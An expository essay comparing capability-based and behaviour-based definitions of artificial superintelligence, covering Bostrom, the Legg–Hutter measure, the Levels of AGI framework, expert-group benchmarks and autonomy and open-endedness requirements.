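# Defining superintelligence by capability or by behaviour, and what each definition can verify

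## What a definition of superintelligence has to settle

A superintelligence is an intellect far more capable than a human one. The word can cover more than machines, but almost everyone now uses it to mean an artificial system, often shortened to ASI, for artificial superintelligence. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) argued for expecting superhuman machines within the first third of the twenty-first century. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined the term as an intellect which "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", and later papers keep quoting this definition. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) repeats it almost word for word and also defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means an AI system roughly as capable as a human across most cognitive tasks.

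Few people object to any of that, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Some definitions consider only what a system can do. Others also require it to act on its own, behave consistently from week to week, or have a record of working outside the laboratory. A system could excel on every test and still have no such record, and whether to call it superintelligent would then depend only on the definition.

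### Bostrom's definition and its three forms

Bostrom's definition requires a superintelligence to exceed human performance in "virtually all domains". A chess program that beats every human alive does not qualify, because chess is only one domain. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) calls such a program a "savant" and illustrates the contrast with a diagram of twenty domains, where the savant exceeds human performance in two and the superintelligence in seventeen. Seventeen out of twenty therefore counts as "virtually all" in that diagram, but Bostrom gave no number. The definition also leaves open what the intellect runs on and whether it is conscious.

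Some domains limit how well anyone can perform. At noughts and crosses, for example, nobody can greatly exceed a careful human, since perfect play on both sides ends in a draw. *Superintelligent*, a 2016 wiki entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, allows for this by requiring a superintelligence to be either better than all humans by a significant margin or optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible. The entry applies this requirement to all cognitive domains, so it is stricter than Bostrom's wording, which allows a few exceptions.

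Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", and Bostrom compares its advantage over humans roughly to that of humans over elephants or chimpanzees. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5* illustrate the three forms with baking, where one baker can be better than another by making a cake faster, making more cakes, or making nicer ones.

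A system can have one of these forms of superintelligence without the others. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) points out that an AI on restricted hardware could think at human speed and still be qualitatively superintelligent. A system that is superintelligent only in speed is more awkward for test designers, because it would earn a human mark on an exam with no time limit. Bostrom argued that any of the three forms could eventually build the other two, so their indirect reach is the same even though each is directly good at different tasks. That may well be true, but ordinary exams don't measure what a system could get done over years of development.

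Bostrom deliberately defined all three forms by performance. He imagined an organisation of superbly coordinated knowledge workers that could run most kinds of business and invent most technologies, yet neglected some catastrophic risk and collapsed. It would still count as a collective superintelligence if its problem-solving were good enough. Bostrom warned against packing every admirable trait into one idea of mental functioning, so anyone who now wants the definition to include stability or a good record needs a reason to depart from that advice.

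### Definition, test and threshold

Arguments about superintelligence regularly confuse its definition with the test for it and the threshold for meeting it. Fever, for example, is defined as a raised body temperature. The test is a thermometer reading, and the threshold might be 38 °C. A doctor can use a different thermometer or threshold without changing what fever means.

The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests test, as Chen (2026) recounts in *On the universal definition of intelligence*. This definition makes intelligence measurable. But IQ scores have risen by roughly 5 to 25 points a generation, many scholars doubt that people became that much more intelligent, and engineers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems. Under Boring's definition, neither the rise in scores nor the programs could count against the test, because intelligence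 is defined as whatever the test measures. Defining superintelligence as a certain score on a particular benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them) creates the same problem. *A Definition of AGI* mostly avoids it by describing a collection of tasks and letting evaluators use the best tests available at the time.

A definition also has to settle where to draw the line. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) finds at least three unstated choices in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what access and effort the comparison allows. Bostrom changes the first of these between chapters of his book. The definition above compares the system with "humans", but a chapter later, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in a public lecture, Bostrom compares it with "the best current human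 minds". A system that far outdoes the typical adult in nineteen domains of twenty but beats the leading specialists in only two would be a superintelligence on a lenient reading of the earlier wording, but would fall far short of the later one.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set the bar even higher in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, at the level of large groups of human experts. They add that this bar rises as better tools make people more capable. They don't draw an exact line because they think intelligence lies on a continuum and a rough characterisation is enough for their purposes.

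These choices can change whether a system qualifies. Aguilera Briones tested one claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, against six positions. The claim passed under definitions based on task performance but failed under those based on levels of capability, on a psychometric profile and on efficiency at learning new skills. It could not be decided under an economic definition without evidence that machines were replacing workers, and a sceptical position allowed no yes-or-no verdict at all. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts deserve little weight today. But they all rest on the same evidence, and more evidence of that kind would not obviously have made them agree.

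### What a system can do and what it does

A model is a trained network that takes an input and produces an output. A scaffold is the software around the model, which provides tools, memory and prompts and calls the model in a loop. An agent is a model and scaffold that together work through a task over many steps.

The test scores used to judge capability record a system's behaviour on a particular occasion. Evaluators infer capability from that behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system has a capability just when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". A system that fails a test may therefore lack the capability, or the testers may have failed to draw it out. Because the account requires reliable success, anyone who defines superintelligence by capability also has to consider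 repeated performance.

The useful contrast, then, is between what a system can do at its best under test and what it does over time in use. Researchers call the tendencies that matter in use propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes capability as what a subject can do and propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but is also biased about age or gender. Such a system can produce the best allocation but often will produce a worse one.

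The same researchers gave the difference a mathematical form. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a(\theta - b))$$

Here $\theta$ is the system's ability, $b$ is the difficulty of the task, $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them, and $\sigma$ is the logistic curve, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When ability equals difficulty the chance of success is one half, and more ability always helps. For a propensity they multiply two such curves:

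$$P(\text{success}) = A\,\sigma(a(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a(b_u - \theta))$$

Now $\theta$ is the strength of a tendency, and success is likely only when $\theta$ lies between a lower limit $b_l$ and an upper limit $b_u$. The factor $A$ rescales the peak to 1. As $b_u$ goes to infinity, the formula reduces to the capability formula.

One of their examples offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The expected values are 10, 15 and 5 dollars. A timid system takes the certain 10 dollars and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of 500, so both miss the option with the highest expected value.

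More ability is better, so a definition of superintelligence can set a superhuman minimum for it. Superhuman caution, however, would not be good on every task. A definition that includes behaviour therefore has to specify an acceptable range for traits like caution, and the conditions under which the system must stay within it.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found evidence that propensities can be measured. They pushed six families of language models in either direction on four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering questions beyond their knowledge. Estimates from one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks, and ability and propensity together predicted results better than either did alone. The researchers deliberately made their propensity tasks easy so that ability would not limit the results. We can therefore still only guess how much propensity matters on very hard work.

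A system's behaviour also depends on its environment. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which concerns agents working across organisational boundaries, notes that an organisation in control of the whole system can simulate the other agents with full knowledge of their design. In an open environment, an agent may encounter anything, and conditions keep changing, so old evaluations become outdated. The less a deployer knows about the conditions of use, the more evaluation has to rely on capability. Evidence about behaviour is therefore scarcest in the settings where supporters of a behavioural definition would most like to have it.

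### Three jobs for one word

People want a definition for different purposes, and the consequences of a mistake depend on the purpose. A false positive means calling a system superintelligent when it lacks the property the definition is meant to identify, and a false negative means missing a system that has it.

A vague definition of superintelligence is tolerable when the term is used only to describe a system. If a journalist or laboratory wrongly calls a system superintelligent, readers will overestimate it, and the opposite mistake will leave them complacent. In either case, anyone who wants to know more can look at what the system does.

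If two forecasters bet on whether superintelligence will arrive by 2030, a false positive and a false negative are about equally bad, because either one pays the wrong person. The forecasters most need a rule they would both apply the same way, but they often lack one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the apparent disagreement about AGI timelines to differences in definition.

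When a rule relies on the definition, which error is worse depends on what the rule does. If a law halts the training of any superintelligent system, a false positive delays a harmless product, but a false negative lets through a system the law was meant to stop. For this reason, Aguilera Briones argues that a definition meant to trigger early protection can rationally accept false alarms. If the rule instead loosens a restriction, for instance by letting a superintelligent system run a hospital without supervision, a false positive is more dangerous because it allows a system that isn't superintelligent to run the hospital.

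If a definition keeps its capability requirement and adds others, the set of systems that qualify can shrink but not grow. Adding a requirement for autonomy or a track record therefore reduces false positives but risks more false negatives. That tradeoff is good for the hospital but poor for the halt on training, because waiting for a track record would delay the halt until the system had already been at work for some time.

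### Carnap's yardstick

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap faced a similar confusion over the word "probability" in the mid-twentieth century. According to Chen, Carnap proposed that we stop asking which definition is correct, because an exact definition of a loose everyday concept can only be more or less satisfactory. He judged such definitions by four criteria.

The new concept should be close enough to the old one to replace it in most cases. The match can be loose. Zoologists improved the concept of "fish" by excluding whales, but nobody would accept a definition of intelligence as sprinting speed. This criterion is weaker than usual for superintelligence because the everyday word came into use without agreed examples, so supporters of capability and behaviour definitions can each plausibly say that theirs is what everyone meant.

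Bostrom's definition is inexact because "greatly", "virtually all" and "of interest" each leave room for argument. Chen adds that some words, such as "memory", change meaning when applied to machines instead of people. "Autonomous" and "stable" may do the same, so adding behaviour to a definition does not by itself make it more exact.

Carnap also wanted a concept to be fruitful, meaning that it helps researchers state general laws. Quantities tend to do this better than comparisons, and comparisons better than yes-or-no classes, which puts "superintelligent" at a disadvantage as a label. Chen checks for fruitfulness by asking whether researchers can afford to run the test, and whether a system that beats another in the test will probably also do so in similar conditions in the world. Capability definitions are usually cheaper to test. The best argument for adding behaviour is the concern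 that test results may not hold outside the test.

Simplicity matters least and is mostly a tiebreaker. The criteria also trade off against each other. Defining intelligence as speed at solving 1,000 equations would be simple and exact but would miss most of what people mean by the word. Aguilera Briones, who builds on the same four criteria, adds that their weight depends on what the definition is for.

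Carnap concluded that people used "probability" for two concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept covered both. "Superintelligence" may also refer to two concepts, peak ability and dependable conduct. If so, arguing over which is the real one is pointless, and speakers should say which they mean.

The definition matters in practice in late 2026 because legislators and forecasters already use the word "superintelligence" and have to apply it to AI systems with uneven abilities. AI systems now produce proofs in famous areas of mathematics. Genewein and colleagues list one for the forced Navier–Stokes problem. The proof shows that solutions to the equations of fluid flow under an outside force can blow up in finite time. Yet according to Anthropic's figures from November, its Claude Fable 5.2 still fails more than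 half of the paid freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

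## Definitions by capability

In the 1960s the mathematician I. J. Good defined a superintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) quotes this definition and takes it to mean that the machine far surpasses every human in every intellectual domain. Most capability definitions since then, including Bostrom's, also require the machine to do better than certain humans at certain tasks. One well-known exception uses a formula that does not refer to humans.

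### An average over every possible task

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) starts from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. In its model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, but the environment determines what earns it, so the model can represent a chess game, a puzzle or a job. In one example, a player bets on how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. The best guess is always one if the coins are fair, but if they are biased, an intelligent player eventually notices and changes its guess.

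They then combined performance in all such environments into one score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, written as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, written as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
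- $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular idealised computer, called the reference machine.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
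- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The sum needs weights because there are infinitely many environments, and equal weights would not give a finite average. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that expects simple patterns will do better under these weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and performance across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

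The formula gives sensible results for simple cases. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all others. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build AIXI because no computer can calculate $K$ in general.

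Legg and Hutter call AIXI "super intelligent", but they set no score at which superintelligence begins. They also didn't know where humans would fall on the scale. They suspected that some learning algorithms might score close to humans, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses. The formula therefore ranks agents but doesn't identify which are superhuman.

### Changing the reference machine

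The weights depend on the reference machine, so the choice of machine can change the ranking. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Agent A's total is 0.5 + 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.575. Agent B's is 0.2 + 0.225 + 0.1125 = 0.5375, so A is more intelligent. On a reference machine where the third environment needs only one bit and the first needs three, B is more intelligent although neither agent has changed, because A's total falls to 0.275 and B's rises to 0.725.

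Switching universal machines can change the weights greatly even when it changes the complexities only slightly, because complexity is in the exponent of each weight. The usual defence is that the choice of machine barely affects complexity, since any universal machine can imitate any other using a translator program, and switching therefore changes each complexity by at most the length of a translator. In the example, no complexity changed by more than two bits, but that was enough to multiply or divide a weight by four and reverse the ranking. A change of twenty bits could alter a weight by a factor of about a million.

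Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine can move an agent's score from almost one end of the scale to the other. They imagined an environment in which one particular first action earns full reward forever and any other earns nothing. A suitable reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the weight, so every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999 and every other agent scores below 0.001. AIXI built for a different machine would also score below 0.001 if it started with the wrong action.

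Leike and Hutter also showed that any agent a computer could run, even one that does nothing, can score as close to the maximum as one likes if the machine that sets the weights is chosen to suit it. Such a machine puts most of the weight on a world that cuts off all reward as soon as there is any departure from that agent's behaviour. They concluded that Legg–Hutter intelligence, a measure Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective".

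Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried this with one simple reference machine. Their test ranked a set of agents in a sensible order, and small changes to the machine left the results qualitatively the same. This is decent evidence that the measure gives sensible and stable results on ordinary machines, whereas Leike and Hutter call the machines in their own proofs unnatural.

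Nobody has found a good definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, which failed because the calculation does not converge. Another proposal would allow only machines with short translators to and from some standard machine, but someone has to choose the standard. Requiring short translators also may not exclude much. In Leike and Hutter's construction, a machine that makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy until its expected reward falls below 0.001 can run the ordinary machine's programs with only about ten extra bits.

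*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message would be the volume of the smallest physical device that could compute it. This measure is objective, at least in principle. But the paper also reports that Ray Solomonoff, who founded this branch of mathematics, found an objective machine and rejected it because it contained no prior information about the world.

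Another reply accepts that the measure depends on the machine and treats this as useful. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) suggests that the dependence may reflect many kinds of intelligence. Someone who wants to measure chess intelligence can pick a machine on which chess-like environments are easy to program. This is probably the best reply, but it gives up on a single neutral scale, because whoever picks the machine decides which abilities count.

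*Is Complexity an Illusion?* (2024) goes further and argues that simplicity is the wrong thing to reward, since Leike's work suggests that it need not correlate with objective performance. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects to how steeply the weights fall as complexity increases. Almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet those at or below 100 bits almost completely determine an agent's score. An agent could therefore excel at a great many complicated tasks and barely raise its score.

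A definition cannot avoid weights by requiring a superintelligence to do better at every task, at least when "every task" means every computable environment. A system that beat another everywhere would win under any weights, but Leike and Hutter's paper rules this out too. For any way of behaving, they construct an environment that rewards it and punishes a rival. In an example from Legg and Hutter, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". "Yes" wins the note, so by the thirteenth note any sensible person says yes, and the stranger shoots them. Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might have said no and lived.

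No machine, however intelligent, can beat a human in every possible environment. A workable definition has to restrict the tasks to ones people care about, allow some exceptions, or both. The phrase "virtually all domains of interest" in Bostrom's definition is vague, but it does both, and there is a good mathematical reason for it.

The formula also fits awkwardly with the idea of capability as what a system can do at its best, because it scores what the agent actually does. An agent that skilfully avoids reward gets the lowest possible intelligence score. Leike and Hutter point out that this is exactly as hard as getting the highest score, because swapping rewards and punishments turns one problem into the other.

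### Beating every individual human

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) returned to comparing machines with people in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*. Most of the group, including Legg, worked at Google DeepMind. They rate a system on performance (how well it does a task) and generality (how many tasks it can do that well). A "Competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "Expert" system reaches the 90th percentile and a "Virtuoso" system the 99th. A "Superhuman" system, the top level, outperforms all humans. They call it an artificial superintelligence if it does so across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

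The percentiles refer only to adults who have the relevant skill. A system's written English, for example, is compared with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The top level doesn't require any particular margin, so a system that narrowly beat the best human at each task would qualify, though it would not meet Good's requirement that a machine "far surpass" humans.

Two of the paper's six principles are central to the capability view, and one is to judge capabilities rather than processes. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects. Scientists have no agreed way to test a machine for consciousness, so a definition that required it would be impractical. Machines also don't seem to need to learn the way humans do, since language models perform so well without doing so. The group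 allows that research into the inner workings of networks might someday make process-based measures possible.

The other principle is to judge a system's potential rather than its deployment. A system should qualify once it has shown that it can perform the required tasks at the required level. OpenAI defines AGI in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues object that laws, ethical concerns or public opposition might prevent a system from doing such work even if it were capable. Testing potential also lets evaluators check for dangerous abilities in a closed environment before release.

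This argument is persuasive up to a point, but "Levels of AGI" shows that "potential" is less simple than it sounds. The paper rates the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it draws better than most people, but says the system might only be Competent in practice, since most users struggle to write prompts that bring out its best work. It therefore calls for tests that approximate performance in use rather than idealised performance. It also says that a model that can write code but often gets it wrong is not yet performing well enough, so the paper's definition of capability already includes some dependability.

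"Levels of AGI" leaves autonomy out of its definitions of AGI and superintelligence. It uses a separate scale, from no AI to a fully autonomous agent, to describe how people choose to use a system. Someone could build an AGI and use it only as a tool. On this view, autonomy matters a great deal for risk but does not determine whether a system is an AGI or a superintelligence.

The paper proposes no test. It leaves open which tasks to include and what share of them a system must pass, though Morris and colleagues expect the share to be very high and probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. Aguilera Briones rates the framework as only partly specified on its tests, on how human percentiles map to levels, and on who may revise them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) builds on the levels with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match. This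 should help more with AGI than with superintelligence, because a list of human abilities would leave out any that no human has. Morris and colleagues expected that a superintelligence might have some of these, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals.

### Beating a whole research field

Genewein and colleagues, again including Legg and Hutter, place an AGI at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. They set the bar for an ASI at the level of large groups of human experts, across virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They define a group's level as the best that people recruited from the whole human population could achieve when well coordinated. That best may come from one outstanding individual or a team of the ideal size, so adding people to the pool cannot lower the bar.

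Comparing a machine with humans is difficult because humans can use machines. In the extreme case, a group of experts could do any task by building a superintelligence and giving it the task, so nothing could outperform them and count as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues avoid this by fixing the conditions of the comparison. The system must reliably outperform hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and culture available in 2010. Each group would be about the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. The system should also finish sooner, "say by a factor of 10 or more".

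The numbers are rough, but the definition is demanding. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of expert labour. The system would have to produce something better within about a year, and do so reliably in virtually every field.

On some tasks the bar may be even higher than it looks. Experts in 2010 had computers, so a group with ten years to spend on the board game Go would presumably write Go software instead of training players, and a superintelligence would have to beat their best program. On other tasks the extra people hardly help. Ten thousand poets are unlikely to write a much better sonnet than the best of them would alone, so the bar for sonnets is close to what one person can do.

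Genewein and colleagues also considered a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of humans to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. An advantage of this definition is that nobody has to imagine what experts would have done with 2010 technology. They rejected it partly because it is harder to meet than the other definition, possibly much harder if people with AI tools can keep contributing long after machines have met the other one. They also thought it would mislead, because even if humans could add no useful thinking, people would still be needed to use the system for things they find worthwhile, and so would be far from obsolete.

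### The wording of the 2025 Statement

The best-known public use of the word "superintelligence" is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute released on October 22, 2025. The statement, reproduced in the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed it by the time of the newsletter.

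The call for a ban on superintelligence doesn't define the term, but its introduction says leading AI companies hope to build systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". One signatory used the same wording in Asia Times. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) shortened it to AI that is "vastly more capable than humans". The shorter version drops "all humans" and "essentially all cognitive tasks", so a reader could apply it to a system that is far better than humans at only a few tasks.

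The Statement treats safety and control as conditions for lifting the ban, not as part of the definition of superintelligence. This is sensible, because a ban that covered only well-behaved systems would miss the ones the signatories fear most.

### What each definition leaves open

Every one of these definitions depends on at least five choices, and none of them makes all five explicit.

| Definition | Which humans | Which tasks | What share | What margin | What resources |
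|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any human, however clever | Intellectual activities | All | "Far surpass" | Unstated |
| Legg and Hutter | None | All computable environments | All, weighted by simplicity | No threshold | Unlimited computing |
| Morris and colleagues | Every individual | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Very high, but not fixed | Any | Human tools left open |
| Genewein and colleagues | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Domains of human interest and activity | Virtually all | Better, and about ten times faster | Ten years and 2010 technology for the humans; unstated for the system |
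| Statement on Superintelligence | "All humans" | Cognitive tasks | "Essentially all" | "Significantly" | Unstated |

It is hard to decide what share of tasks a system must pass. A system that must pass 95% of 1,000 tasks can fail fifty, and those fifty might include everything involved in running a laboratory. The result also depends on how the list divides up tasks. Listing programming separately for each of fifty languages makes it count fifty times. This is the reference-machine problem again, since any overall score needs weights and somebody has to choose them.

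A more basic disagreement is whether a definition of intelligence should include limits on computing resources. Legg and Hutter argue that it should not. If such limits are unavoidable, they say, a definition need not mention them. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that we would not call a rat more intelligent than a human for solving the same problems with a smaller brain. They are even willing to count an absurdly large table of precomputed answers as intelligent, provided that it works across a huge range of environments.

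The computer scientist Pei Wang takes the opposite view and defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources, a definition cited in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025). Legg and Hutter's rat is a strong argument about what intelligence is, but cost matters more than they allow when predicting how a system will affect the world. A system that needs a billion dollars of computing for each answer might pass every test of capability and still change very little, at least until computing became cheaper.

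The comparison also depends on what resources the humans have. Morris and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is the realistic alternative. By the same reasoning, an AI scientist might need to be compared with a human scientist who uses AI. Genewein and colleagues chose 2010 technology to keep the standard fixed, but their comparison moves further from real working conditions every year.

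### Four test cases

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, meets none of the definitions because it plays only Go. Morris and colleagues put it at Virtuoso level among narrow systems, one level below its successor AlphaZero. AlphaGo would presumably score as badly as Deep Blue on the Legg–Hutter measure.

AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence, fails for the same reason. Morris and colleagues rate it as Superhuman in its narrow domain because it outperforms the world's top scientists at prediction. Whether it outperforms a large group of experts is less clear, because even in one narrow domain the answer can depend on how the task is worded. Given ten years and a single protein, the experts could measure the shape in a laboratory, and AlphaFold could hardly improve on a good measurement. If the task were to find the shapes of a hundred million proteins,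 the experts would run out of time and AlphaFold would outperform them.

A system that matched human experts in every field but never exceeded them is harder to classify. Morris and colleagues would place it at Expert or Virtuoso level, below superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say it would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between their AGI and their ASI.

Whether the system counts as superintelligent under the Statement depends on how "all humans" is read. If it means each person taken individually, the system qualifies, because no human is an expert in more than a few fields and the system would outperform any given person on nearly all tasks. The system does not qualify if it must outperform everyone on the same task, since some specialist would do almost any task just as well. A prohibition based on the first reading would take effect much earlier than one based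 on the second. Good's definition excludes the system on either reading, because it allows no exceptions and the system would not outperform specialists in their own fields.

The final case is a million copies of that expert-level system working together. Genewein and colleagues explicitly allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances. If the copies worked at human speed and could divide the labour perfectly, they would complete 200,000 years of expert work in about ten weeks, well within the one-year limit. But many problems can't be divided so neatly. When the result of one experiment determines the design of the next, extra copies have to wait. If a project contains more than a year of such steps, no number of copies working at human speed could finish it in time. According to the report, it is an open question which kinds of problems a group of AI systems can solve better than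 a single system.

Comparing the million copies with individual humans makes the test much easier to pass, perhaps too easy. A large company of ordinary people can already do many things that no individual can, but few would call it superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues chose groups of experts as their standard partly to avoid having to decide where an individual ends and a collective begins. But their standard has the odd consequence that one copy of a model might fall far short of superintelligence while a million copies meet the definition, so the answer can depend on how much hardware the model's owner can afford.

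## Definitions that add requirements on behaviour

Several researchers require more than good performance before they call a system generally intelligent or superintelligent. Depending on the definition, the system must also work without direction, keep inventing and improving, behave coherently over time, or succeed in actual use. Most of the definitions combine two or more of these requirements. A few define AGI rather than superintelligence but raise the same problems.

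### Autonomy

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's 2018 charter requires systems to be "highly autonomous" but doesn't specify the degree or kind of autonomy. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes weak autonomy, in which a system chooses how to pursue goals that someone else has set, from strong autonomy, in which it also sets its own goals and values. Few employers want a worker that sets its own goals, so OpenAI presumably meant weak autonomy.

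Researchers can test weak autonomy by removing instructions. *ASI-Bench* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 research projects in 11 scientific fields and gives AI agents four versions of each project, all with the same data and scoring. The first version spells out the whole procedure, the second gives only the method, and the third gives only the goal and the data. The fourth adds irrelevant information to the third. Across 18 combinations of model and scaffold, the average score fell from 50.91 on the first version to 29.10 on the second and 26.62 on the third. Most of the drop came from removing the step-by-step procedure, and removing the method as well lowered the score only slightly. Adding irrelevant information made almost no difference.

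With full instructions, Claude Opus 5 scored 72.29 on the test, almost the same as the 71.78 scored by GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. Without the instructions, Sol scored 51.60 and Opus 5 scored 40.70, although Opus 5 had a single run. Newer models have come out since the benchmark appeared in August, so the scores are weak evidence about today's best systems. But they do suggest that skill at guided work doesn't reliably predict skill at unguided work.

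A test of weak autonomy is still a test of what a system can do, so a capability definition could cover weak autonomy by including "complete a research project from a short brief" among its tasks. Strong autonomy is harder to cover this way because it concerns where a system's goals come from, which a test score doesn't measure.

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) reads the letters A-G-I as autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Many systems have one or two of these, but only humans currently combine high levels of all three. Aguirre argues that this combination would let machines replace people wholesale, and proposes strict legal liability for developers who build systems that have it. "Tool AI", which lacks this combination and stays under human control, would face lighter rules. The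 definition is therefore meant to pick out the systems that Aguirre considers most dangerous.

Aguirre's definition of superintelligence doesn't mention autonomy. A table in the essay defines full AGI as a system "capable of autonomously performing roughly all human intellectual tasks" at expert level or beyond. It then defines superintelligence as a system "far surpassing human capabilities across all domains, outperforming collective human expertise". Taken literally, these definitions would allow a machine that only answered questions to be a superintelligence without being an AGI. Aguirre describes the categories as points along continuous spectra, so the autonomy requirement probably carries over to superintelligence, but the wording doesn't make this clear.

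### Continued novelty and self-improvement

A system could work without supervision and still only repeat what people already know. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, accept the capability definition from "Levels of AGI" and argue that any system meeting it must also be open-ended. They reason that human societies advance by endlessly producing new knowledge, so a system that outdoes humans across a wide range of tasks must be able to do this too.

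Their definition involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs or strategies, and an observer who studies the earlier ones to predict the later ones. The system is novel if, given what the observer has learned by any particular moment, there is always an artifact further in the future that is harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the sequence always makes any given future artifact easier to predict. An open-ended system is both. In symbols, let $\ell(t,T)$ be the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$ artifacts, and let $\mathbb{E}$ stand for the average over chance. The two conditions are:

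$$\text{Novel: for all } t<T \text{ there is a } T'>T \text{ with } \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

$$\text{Learnable: for all } t<t'<T,\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition because the observer soon learns that it is static, and after that it gets no harder to predict. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, what it shows is novel but not learnable, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

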